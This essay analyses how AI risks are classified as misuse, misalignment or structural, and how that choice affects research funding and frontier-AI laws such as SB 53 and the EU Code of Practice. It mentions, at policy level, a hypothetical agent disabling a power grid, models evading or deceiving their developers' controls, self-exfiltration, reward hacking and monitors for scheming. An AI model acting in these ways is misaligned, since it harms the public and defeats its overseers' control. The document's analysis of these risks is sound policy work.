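People at the company may have disagreed about the risk, and its public statements may not show whether it expected a substantial one. Critch and Russell cite a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If signing it means that a person expected a substantial risk, any unintended disaster caused by a signatory's company counts as wilful indifference, however carefully the company tested its models. A developer that took precautions could reply that it no longer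 expected a substantial risk, but then the label depends on how confident it was in those precautions.

Asking what the developer expected also favours developers that don't look for problems. The shortened tests left the company with less evidence of danger, so it can more easily say, truthfully, that it didn't expect the blackout.

The law has a better way of dealing with this, which David Krueger, the critic of the word "accident", summarised in a reply to Clarke on the Effective Altruism Forum page *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*. The law distinguishes between someone who intends a harm, knows it will follow as a side effect, knows it might follow, or doesn't know but should have. The harm is an accident only if nobody could have expected them to know. "Worse than expected" covers both negligence and genuine accidents, although people would usually want to treat them very differently.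 On Krueger's scale, the developer can't escape responsibility by pleading ignorance, because it should have run the tests.

### Malice, incompetence and incentives

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) returned to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea that structure is a way of looking at any risk. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. They suggested asking how much a given risk would fall if people changed the incentives behind it, and comparing that with the effect of other measures.

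They still described two groups of risks that this perspective brings out, divided by whether AI would be the immediate cause of the harm. Clarke later commented that this now seemed to him mostly a confusing abstraction. He preferred to say that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. One could call a disaster misuse if it was mostly due to malice, an accident if mostly due to incompetence and structural if mostly due to incentives, but he thought it unclear what "mostly" meant.

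Clarke's list is easy to apply to the people in the blackout. The customer was malicious, the developer and the grid operator were under commercial pressure, and someone may have been incompetent. It's harder to apply to the agent. If even a competent developer with plenty of time could have produced a model that attacks power grids, because nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably, then part of the cause was shared ignorance. Someone using Clarke's list should probably add shared ignorance to it, or they may blame a developer's engineers for a problem the whole field has failed to solve.

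### Three codes for each risk

Another way to avoid a single label is to record several facts about a risk separately. The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository* does this for 1,725 entries from 74 published frameworks. It codes each risk by entity (whether people or an AI system cause it), intent (whether the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether it occurs before or after deployment). Each category also has an "other" option for risks that fit more than one answer or are described in too little detail.

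If someone coded the blackout this way, the result would depend on whether they took it apart first:

| Event | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer cuts its tests | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment |
| The customer orders a theft | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| The agent disables the grid | AI | Disputed: did it expect the grid to fail? | After deployment |
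| The whole blackout | Other | Other | Other |

The codes describe the separate events fairly well but give almost no information about the blackout as a whole. They also leave out connections between the events, such as the possibility that longer tests would have revealed what the agent would do. The repository's team acknowledges that many risks come from interactions between people and AI systems, and found that existing frameworks rarely explain these interactions.

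*The AI risk repository* codes risks from across the literature by cause and intent, and the results are fairly evenly split. Of the risks described in enough detail to code, 42 per cent are caused by an AI system, 38 per cent by people, and the rest are coded "other". Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 per cent. These totals don't show that writers disagree about any particular risk, because writers could agree on how to code every risk and the totals could still be evenly split.

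Some kinds of risk should get consistent codes almost by definition. Fraud and deliberate attacks, for example, require a person with bad intentions, at least when a person is using the AI. The codes for dangerous capabilities are much harder to predict. Under the repository's description, mass harm could come from malicious people, misaligned systems or simple failure, so a model that can break into computer networks could receive almost any combination of codes.

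The figures on timing are more clearly relevant to the blackout. Only 13 per cent of the listed risks arise before deployment, compared with 62 per cent afterwards, so someone who relied on published lists would find much less about shortened tests than about what happens once a model is in use. The lists may still be right, since nobody knows what share of the real risks arises at each stage.

The codes also record how each framework presents a risk, which may differ from what would actually cause it. One reviewer assigned the codes, and the team hasn't formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same ones. The paper suggests that regulators could use training requirements for risks caused by people and technical standards for those caused by AI. But it says many "AI risks" require human action during design, development or governance. Knowing that the agent disabled the grid therefore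 isn't enough to decide whether to change the model or the company's testing policy.

### A remedy for each feature

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, links the features of a risk directly to remedies. It describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm, whether an AI system causes it by succeeding or by failing, whether one agent or many are involved, and whether outsiders suffer.

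Most answers have their own measures. Developers can reduce intentional harm by checking who their customers are and protecting their models from theft. For unintentional harm, Chin recommends stronger accountability and analysis of past incidents. If a risk comes from many interacting agents, someone should map the interactions. Where small failures can set off larger ones, Chin suggests methods that analyse the whole system and rules that address structural constraints. In the blackout, the theft was intentional but no person intended the damage to the grid, so the measures for intentional and unintentional harm both apply, and nobody has to decide which kind of disaster it mostly was.

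A single label can still mislead someone who relies on the category instead of studying the case. Chin describes cyberattacks in general as intentional, linear, the work of a single agent and "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved. Someone who classified the blackout as a cyberattack and applied this description would miss the competition between developers and the households that lost power.

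Some of the answers are also questionable. Chin gives biological weapons the same "internalized" code, although the victims of a pandemic have no part in making the weapon. For gradual loss of control, the paper's discussion and summary table differ on two of the seven dimensions. Chin admits that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and the choice of answers seems subjective too.

### Early blame and unclear budgets

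A serious objection to sorting risks by accountability is that it requires people to assign blame before they know the facts. "Wilful indifference" is an accusation, and an investigator should make it only after finding out what the company knew. The Uber crash was too small for Critch and Russell's scheme, but it shows the difficulty. Early reports of faulty perception would have suggested the "worse than expected" category, while the manager's warning email and the lack of a safety division point towards indifference.

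Critch and Russell use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean only that no one is uniquely accountable, but the phrase, like "structural", could mislead people into thinking that no one is accountable at all.

These problems matter less before a disaster, when a planner can work through all the questions and imagine how each type might happen without accusing anyone. Critch and Russell mostly use the scheme this way, and it directs attention to risks, such as the production web, that a search for one misaligned system would miss.

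Critch and Russell illustrate their types with stories, and Chin codes six risks, but neither paper tests whether a regulator or company would make different or better decisions after using its scheme. The main report on *The AI risk repository* recommends the codes to managers, regulators and auditors, but doesn't test this either. A simple experiment would give officials the same account of the blackout, add a single label for some and a list of features for others, and compare the measures they chose.

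People who control budgets have a more practical objection, that nobody may take responsibility for a risk with several labels. A research director has a fairly good idea of which team to fund when a risk is labelled "misalignment", but not when it is labelled "partly malice, partly incentives". Google DeepMind's advice to combine defences in mixed cases works reasonably well inside one company, which can employ both security staff and alignment researchers, but it doesn't cover the company's rivals.

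Dividing the money according to how much each cause contributed won't solve this, because causes that work together don't have separate shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blackout happens if and only if a customer orders a theft (a 50 per cent chance), the model is one that would attack the grid (20 per cent) and the tests miss this (50 per cent). If these chances are independent, the probability of a blackout is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. Halving any one of them reduces it to 2.5 per cent, so a funder should start with whichever is cheapest to halve.

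Clarke and Whittlestone recommended this kind of comparison for incentives, and it can give people specific tasks. A security team could check customers while a regulator set minimum testing times, even if they disagreed about what kind of disaster they were preventing. But someone would have to estimate how much each measure reduces the risk and what it costs. Chin doesn't assign probabilities to any of the six risks, and the repository doesn't include the likelihood or severity of its risks.

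## Whether the label moves research money

Funders rarely have estimates like these when they invite proposals, so they have to describe the work they want in broader terms. Several have named programmes after a category of risk. If labels affect funding, research described as alignment should get money that the same research wouldn't get under another name. Published grant totals can't settle this, because they show roughly how much money is available under each name but not what the same research would have received under a different one.

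### Two programmes from one institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has run one programme on alignment and another on something close to structural risk.

The Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with over £15m. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners had raised the total to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, by the time it announced its first 60 awards.

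The Systemic Safety Grants are older. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes their subject as the broader risks to society from deploying AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. A model tester might ask whether a model could help with a cyberattack, while a systemic safety researcher would ask how well a country's infrastructure would withstand the attack. The grants' subject is narrower than structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe understood it. In the hypothetical blackout, a systemic grant could easily pay for a study of how the grid operator adopted AI, but a study of the competition that shortened the developer's tests would fit less easily.

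The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase of these grants at £4m and the whole fund at £8.5m. The AI Security Institute announced the 20 winners in *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Grants from the Alignment Project can be five times as large, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* mentions even larger ones in some cases.

| | Alignment Project | Systemic Safety Grants |
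|---|---|---|
| Money | £27m | £4m in the first phase, £8.5m planned in all |
| Applications | Over 800 | Over 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 82 |
| Awards | 60 | 20 |
| Usual maximum grant | £1m | £200,000 |

The Alignment Project has more than three times the money planned for systemic safety, and nearly seven times what the first phase offered. Both programmes funded about 7 per cent of their applicants, so a shortage of people who wanted to work on systemic safety can't explain the difference in budgets, although the applications may have differed in quality.

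The programmes also differed in ways unrelated to their names. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* invited "exploratory or proof-of-concept" projects in a field the institute was trying to start, and it planned to invite larger proposals later. The Alignment Project opened after another year of progress in AI and had companies, charities and foreign governments as partners from the beginning. A government may reasonably spend less on a first experiment than on an international programme.

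OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total. Without it, the programme would still have had £21.4m, or two and a half times the whole systemic fund, so OpenAI's money alone doesn't account for the gap. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the programme, but the institute's announcement gives no figures for them, so company money as a whole could explain more of the gap than OpenAI's contribution does.

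These companies have an interest in alignment research because they can use the results in their own models. They would probably gain less from research on how hospitals or local councils cope with AI. That's a reason to expect companies to favour alignment when they fund research, but it isn't evidence that they chose the projects. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

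Even with this support, the Alignment Project hasn't had a second round. In February 2026, the UK government promised one for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed. The institute thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but expected to run other academic grants. The systemic programme has also closed to applicants. A 2025 version of the institute's grants page listed that programme's 20 projects as under way and gave no date for another phase.

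The same page advertised a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyberattacks and AI misuse. A researcher who could honestly describe a project as alignment, misuse or systemic safety would have had a good financial reason to choose alignment.

### How far "alignment" stretches

Some researchers could have made that choice. One of the Alignment Project's 60 awards went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead people with their own interests to a desired result, and on information design, the study of who should know what.

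Bergemann and Morris plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the trade-offs this creates. They will also study what an AI system should remember and forget. Developers can control an AI system's memory in ways that nobody can control a person's, which may give them new ways to influence its behaviour. The project also aims to design institutions and "rules of the game" around AI systems in use.

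Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more work on incentives and institutions, yet here that work is part of an alignment programme. The institute had invited economists and game theorists to apply.

Other funders support similar research under different names. The Systemic Safety Grants include an Edinburgh project on how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games and a Leeds project on cooperation between agents in telecommunications. In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard $140,000 to develop methods to promote cooperation among AI agents. Their work focuses on games in which one agent commits to a strategy and the others respond to it.

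These examples are evidence against the strongest claim about funding, that a funder who thinks in terms of misalignment will give no money to a project about incentives. They're compatible with a weaker claim, that such a project gets funded under any label but gets a larger grant under some.

The alignment label doesn't cover every topic, though. As the institute describes it, the project by Bergemann and Morris is about rules for AI systems and the people who use them, not competition between the companies that build them. An economist who wanted to study why developers cut their testing would probably have to apply for funding elsewhere.

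A flexible label also makes funding totals harder to interpret. If alignment has the most money, researchers will describe more of their existing work as alignment, and recorded alignment spending will rise faster than the amount of new research. This resembles safetywashing but can be honest, since a theory of cooperation may be useful for alignment even if its author started it for another reason.

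### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest private funder of AI safety and spends far more than the British programmes. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient expects to commit over $1bn in 2026.

This includes $160m for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does theoretical and experimental research on alignment. The grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety so far, and several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is guaranteed and $52m depends on how well the organisation recruits and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and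 agreed to the grant within six weeks of their first conversation.

Coefficient's other grants are harder to classify as alignment funding. It is giving $68m over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and is adding programmes on the economics of AI. Redwood Research will get more than $70m over two years, and is known partly for its work on AI control, which assumes that alignment may have failed.

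Coefficient Giving has also invited proposals on both technical safety and governance. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it planned to spend about $40m over five months on technical research. Its call for proposals listed 21 research areas, including one called "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, so this heading combines a typical misuse problem with misalignment. The funder evidently thought the same researchers could work on both.

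Coefficient Giving's governance call covered international cooperation and legal questions such as liability and antitrust law. According to a summary of the *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, grants were typically between $200,000 and $2m a year for one or two years. A team working on liability could therefore get more from Coefficient in a year than most alignment researchers could get from the British government. A range for individual grants isn't comparable with a $40m budget, so these figures don't show which field gets more in total.

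Much of Coefficient's biosecurity spending concerns people who might deliberately cause a pandemic, a danger that usually counts as misuse. That spending rose at least fivefold, from $30m in 2024 to more than $150m in the first part of 2026. AI safety spending should rise about sixfold between 2024 and the end of 2026. The two started from very different amounts, and biosecurity also covers natural outbreaks, but their similar growth suggests that something more general is behind the increase.

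Coefficient gives two reasons for its AI spending that would apply however the threat is labelled. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they expect a wave of new donations that existing organisations should prepare to use.

### Other funders

Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. By one estimate, it will give up to $100m in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, prefers the word "resilience", which it uses to cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Estimates put its planned giving for 2026 at about $1bn, but this includes causes such as life sciences, and the share for AI safety is unclear.

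The label on an AI threat does not always determine the remedy a donor favours. Someone who worries a great deal about AI killing everyone can conclude that the best response is a change in the law rather than technical alignment research. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are meant to reduce existential risk from AI, and the priorities of its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, certificates for data centres and off-switches.

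Money connected to AI companies also funds more than alignment research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, supports the AI Safety Fund, which requested proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5m in grants to 11 organisations. Apollo Research is using its grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect biological threats that mimic known proteins.

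Many grants support whole organisations, so it is difficult to assign the money to one category. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, secured more than $30m from several funders in 2025, including Coefficient and the AI Safety Fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists plans for more technical researchers, fellowships, more events and a new technical governance team. An analyst could count all of this money as alignment funding or divide it between categories, and the two methods would give quite different totals.

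None of these programmes has gradual disempowerment or the concentration of power as its main heading. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes what may be the closest, a Coefficient call worth $10–30m for research and policy work on how advances in AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. The call is part of Coefficient's global health work, not an AI safety budget, so someone who counted only AI safety grants would underestimate what funders spend on AI's effects on society.

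### What companies and universities publish

Companies don't usually publish their research budgets, but their papers are indirect evidence of what they work on. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities.

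Strauss and his co-authors gave the titles and abstracts to an OpenAI language model, which helped them identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort these into eight categories. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a company that contributed one author out of twenty got one twentieth of the credit.

They found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before a model's release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities, but only DeepMind also published more safety papers than every university.

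These findings are weaker evidence about misalignment than they first appear, because Strauss and colleagues count fine-tuning and training on human feedback as alignment. Companies need these methods to turn a raw model into a usable chatbot, so a company could publish a lot of "alignment" research without anyone there worrying about rogue AI. Strauss and colleagues also describe companies' public risk disclosures as almost entirely about malicious use, so the same companies seem to favour the alignment label in their research and the misuse label in their warnings.

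Their best-known figures are that 4 per cent of corporate papers and 6 per cent of academic papers dealt with certain high-stakes topics in deployment, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. Adjusted for authorship, that was 67 of 1,527 corporate papers and 217 of 3,578 academic ones. These are shares of all the papers on generative AI, including those that have nothing to do with safety, so they don't mean that only 4 per cent of corporate safety research was about deployment.

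Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they probably missed some relevant work too. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", and could miss a paper about diagnosing patients. Their search for neglected behavioural risks included "reward-hacking", in which a system gets a good score without doing what its developers wanted. This is a standard example of misalignment in DeepMind's scheme, so even this list of neglected topics includes some alignment research.

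A newer count gives a rather different impression. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Safety papers increased from about 600 (9 per cent of the total) in 2022 to more than 2,000 (12 per cent) in 2025. Among the subjects they searched for, false information and discrimination were the most common, while malicious users and harmful content were much less common. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned AI's effects on people's thinking or mental health, and none was about people losing skills by relying on AI.

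Chalkidis and Søgaard didn't count misalignment as a separate area, so their results can't show whether it crowded out other subjects. But they show that a risk can be neglected even when relatively few papers in the field are about malicious users. What researchers choose to study must therefore depend on something besides competition between misuse and misalignment.

### Other explanations

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. Companies also have legal and commercial reasons not to publish evidence that their products harm people. Both explanations are plausible, but a count of papers can't distinguish between them. Neither depends on the word "alignment" having an influence of its own, since a company trying to avoid lawsuits could neglect research on deployed products whatever it called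 the rest of its work.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes of the pattern they found. Companies have to comply with regulations, which cover subjects such as discrimination, and they want products that people trust. Some harms are easier to identify than others, and researchers like problems on which they can make quick progress. Academics tend to follow the companies, which have more money and computing power. Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that the list relies heavily on their own perceptions.

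Alignment could also get some of its money because it is easier to make progress on. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make non-trivial progress on theoretical problems, and that researchers have more ways to check a theory than to check whether a test score is meaningful. If that is right, a funder could choose alignment because it offers good value. A label could also make a problem easier to solve over time by attracting many researchers to it.

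Funders' existing beliefs are an even more obvious explanation. Someone who already thinks misaligned AI could kill everyone will set up and generously fund an alignment programme. The label then describes the funder's opinion without having caused it. To show that the label mattered, a researcher would need to find a funder whose opinion stayed the same but whose spending changed with the wording.

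Staff time also limits what funders can do. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, claims that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30m in the first year. A funder with so few staff may prefer one grant of $160m to eighty grants of $2m, which favours fields that already have leaders capable of running a large organisation. Coefficient has a reason to make the job sound important in a recruitment post, but it also names staff time as its main constraint in its general account of its work.

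This could disadvantage structural research even if every grantmaker valued it. A historian and a lawyer at different universities might need only $300,000 each, but would take almost as much of a grantmaker's time as a much larger project.

### Testing the wording

One recent case comes a little closer to showing the effect of a budget heading. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed to applicants in early February 2026. Later that month, Coefficient announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer of them than planned. The proposals hadn't changed, so the applicants' chances fell because of a change at Coefficient.

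However, Coefficient may have closed the fund because it had become less enthusiastic about forecasting. If so, the heading and the money were lost for the same reason. The closure shows that applicants benefit from a dedicated budget, but not that the budget's name makes any difference.

A better test would give reviewers identical proposals under different labels. A funder could take old proposals that fit more than one heading, such as those on cooperation between AI agents, and send them to new reviewers. Half would see a proposal described as alignment research and half as systemic safety. Everything else would have to stay the same, including the maximum grant, the number of awards and the reviewers' instructions. With the funder's consent, nobody would need to submit a fake application.

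This would take a lot of proposals if the researchers looked only at which proposals won funding. Suppose that 7 per cent would succeed under one label and 14 per cent under the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, researchers would need about 300 decisions under each label, which is as many as all the applications to the Systemic Safety Grants. Comparing the reviewers' scores would require fewer proposals, because a score contains more information than a yes or no.

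The label could affect funding even if reviewers ignore it, because donors decide how large each programme should be before any reviewer sees a proposal. Someone could test this by giving donors the same list of projects and the same imaginary budget, but randomly varying the headings under which the projects appear. The wording may also affect who applies. A funder could test that by sending university departments differently worded invitations to the same programme and comparing who responds.

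Some effects of the label might take years to appear. In August 2023, people distributing money for Manifund, a charitable grants platform, gave $143,000 to help start an alignment research group called Timaeus. The group grew and later merged with Resolution, which then received its $160m. Manifund tells this story while raising money for similar grants, and Timaeus might have found another early backer. But if early donors had been looking for structural projects instead, a large organisation studying competition between AI developers might now exist, perhaps with funding from Coefficient.

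## Which categories the law uses and whom they bind

A legislature that imposes a duty has to define what triggers it and who must carry it out, whereas a funder can describe a threat loosely and let applicants interpret it. The European Union's recent Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and recent laws in California, New York and Illinois all give developers duties concerning both misuse and loss of control. This differs from the common assumption that the label determines who is bound, with duties falling on users for misuse and on frontier developers for loss of control.

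A better hypothesis is that these texts treat misuse and loss of control alike but leave out harm that builds up gradually through the actions of many people and companies. To test this, we need to look at the exact definitions.

### What the definitions cover

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code gives them a way to comply. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page. The Act's duties bind a company whether or not it signs.

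The safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Providers must always assess these four and must also look for others, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

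The American laws share a definition of "catastrophic risk". California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

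- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or do something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The same wording appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

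| Text | Harm | Category it reflects | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Weapons attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks | Mostly misuse | The model's provider |
| EU Code | Loss of control | Misalignment | The model's provider |
| EU Code | Harmful manipulation | Misuse or misalignment | The model's provider |
| EU Code | Other large-scale risks, with concentration of power among the examples | Partly structural | The model's provider |
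| California, New York, Illinois | Expert-level help with a weapon | Misuse | The frontier developer |
| California, New York, Illinois | An unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime | Misuse, misalignment or a mistake | The frontier developer |
| California, New York, Illinois | Evading control | Misalignment | The frontier developer |

The clause on unsupervised crime is hard to classify because it depends on whether anyone was supervising the model, not on what anyone intended. This makes it useful for a case like the hypothetical blackout, where the agent attacked the grid unsupervised. A court could apply the clause without deciding whether the customer's order or the agent's behaviour was the real problem.

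In December 2026, only the European and Californian duties are in force. The AI Act's duties for these providers have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendment in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

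Most of the Illinois act takes effect on the same day. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start later. An earlier version of the bill gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for both duties.

### The developer's duties for both dangers

A criminal remains responsible for a crime even when the developer has a duty to guard against misuse. Prosecutors could still charge the customer in the blackout with ordering a theft. The new laws add a duty for the company that made the crime easier, so the table's last column hardly changes from row to row.

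Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, count SB 53 and the Code among several recent legal frameworks that address loss of control and include obligations for developers. These obligations are some evidence against the charge that talk of rogue systems protects the companies that build them. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors evade accountability", the Daily Herald reports. But the duties are mostly to plan, publish and report. A developer that breaks SB 53 may have to pay a civil penalty, which doesn't settle who compensates the victims of a disaster.

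Comparing the American laws is also a small test of whether a label changes the duties. California's legislature wrote in its findings that it feared catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. New York's findings mention catastrophic risks without dividing them into categories, yet the definitions that follow are the same. This is only weak evidence that the label makes no difference, because New York was copying California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same basic template, so they should probably count as one decision about categories instead of three.

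The category does make a difference in one area, incident reporting. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These include cases where a model escapes control and injures one person. They also include cases where a model deceives the developer to get round its controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

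Misuse has a higher threshold for reporting. Suppose a customer follows a model's expert advice on making a nerve agent and kills ten people. Nobody has stolen the model and it hasn't escaped control, so the only remaining ground for reporting is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. On the most natural reading, that requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage, so the developer might have no duty to report the attack under these laws. Classifying an incident as misuse rather than misalignment can therefore change what the developer must do afterwards, even though the laws bind the developer in both cases.

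The EU's Code depends less on this distinction because it groups risks by their outcome. It lists misalignment and the motivation of malicious users as possible sources of risk. Its definition of "insider threats" includes both disgruntled employees and AI models that copy themselves out of the company, since a provider has to protect its models from both.

The Code also lists misalignment with human values separately from misalignment with human intent, and it includes public mental health among the things a risk might affect. If the risk is large enough and specific to the most capable models, a provider could therefore have to consider the chatbot for lonely people, which DeepMind's definition of misalignment leaves out.

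### What a "single incident" leaves out

The second half of the hypothesis is right about the most gradual harms. If people slowly lose their jobs and political influence to AI systems, there may be no single incident to report. The casualty threshold also excludes much of this harm, because losing political influence involves no death, injury or loss of property.

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an early draft of SB 53 that covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 but dropped "scheme, or course of conduct". Those words might have covered a series of smaller harms over several months, but they wouldn't have covered gradual disempowerment, because one company's model still had to contribute materially to death, injury or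 property damage.

New York made a similar change. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended law replaced the state's original definition of harm with California's and specified a single incident. New York may have done this so that state laws would match, not because anyone there decided that gradual harm was less important.

Several companies can share in causing a disaster under the definition, because a model only has to contribute "materially" to it. If agents from two developers attacked the same grid at the same time, the definition could apply to both developers. It would be much harder to apply to something like the flash crash of 2010, even if frontier models had done the trading, because trading shares isn't one of the three kinds of conduct on the list, however much damage the trades do together.

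The blackout is a borderline case. The agent's conduct fits the definition, but there might be too few casualties to meet it, and much of the cost of a blackout is lost business. A court would have to decide how much of that lost business counts as damage to, or loss of, property.

The hypothesis is weakest when applied to the EU. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no casualty threshold and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. It covers foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole". The Code tells providers looking for risks beyond the four specified ones to draw on examples that include economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. It also lists conflict or collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk. Speed is only a contributing characteristic, so a slow risk can qualify.

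These structural risks still get less attention than the specified ones. A provider has to identify them itself and show that they're specific to the most advanced capabilities. The drafters also cut some subjects from the list of risks that every provider must assess. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, says the drafters "seesawed" on what counted as systemic, and that the first drafts listed infringements of fundamental rights among the identified risks. In the final version, these infringements are a type of risk to consider but aren't among the four specified risks.

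A more basic limitation is that each provider assesses its own model. A company might honestly conclude that its model adds very little to the concentration of power or the loss of jobs. If ten companies each conclude this about their own models, nobody is responsible for their combined effect. The Code can therefore make a company consider a structural risk that it cannot prevent alone.

### A structural cause without a structural harm

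Although the American laws don't cover structural harm, they can also address a structural cause, such as the competition that led the developer to shorten its tests in the blackout example. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500m, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer had promised weeks of testing in its framework, cutting the tests to days could break the law before any disaster occurred. The developer could lower its standard, but it would have to publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days. Its rivals face the same rule, so none of them can gain an advantage by quietly dropping its commitments.

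However, the law doesn't require the promise to be a good one. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that a July 2025 draft of SB 53 prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain what they do. The final law still lets each developer define its own thresholds. Ten competitors could all comply by publishing frameworks that commit them to only a few days of testing.

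Illinois's audit has the same weakness. Under the earlier version of the bill, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the findings, and it must have access to unredacted documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. This would make it much harder to hide shortened tests. But the auditor compares the developer's behaviour with its own framework, so a low standard that everyone follows would pass. None of the three American laws sets a common minimum for testing, the measure that would do most to slow the race in the earlier example of ten developers.

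### Two meanings of "systemic"

In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" is mainly a matter of scale and capability, though readers could easily mistake it for another name for structural risk. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on those models.

One misaligned model at one company, or one terrorist using a chatbot, can therefore create a systemic risk in the EU sense, even without a race between developers or interaction among many people. A Commission press release, quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, gives easier weapons development and loss of control as examples of systemic risk.

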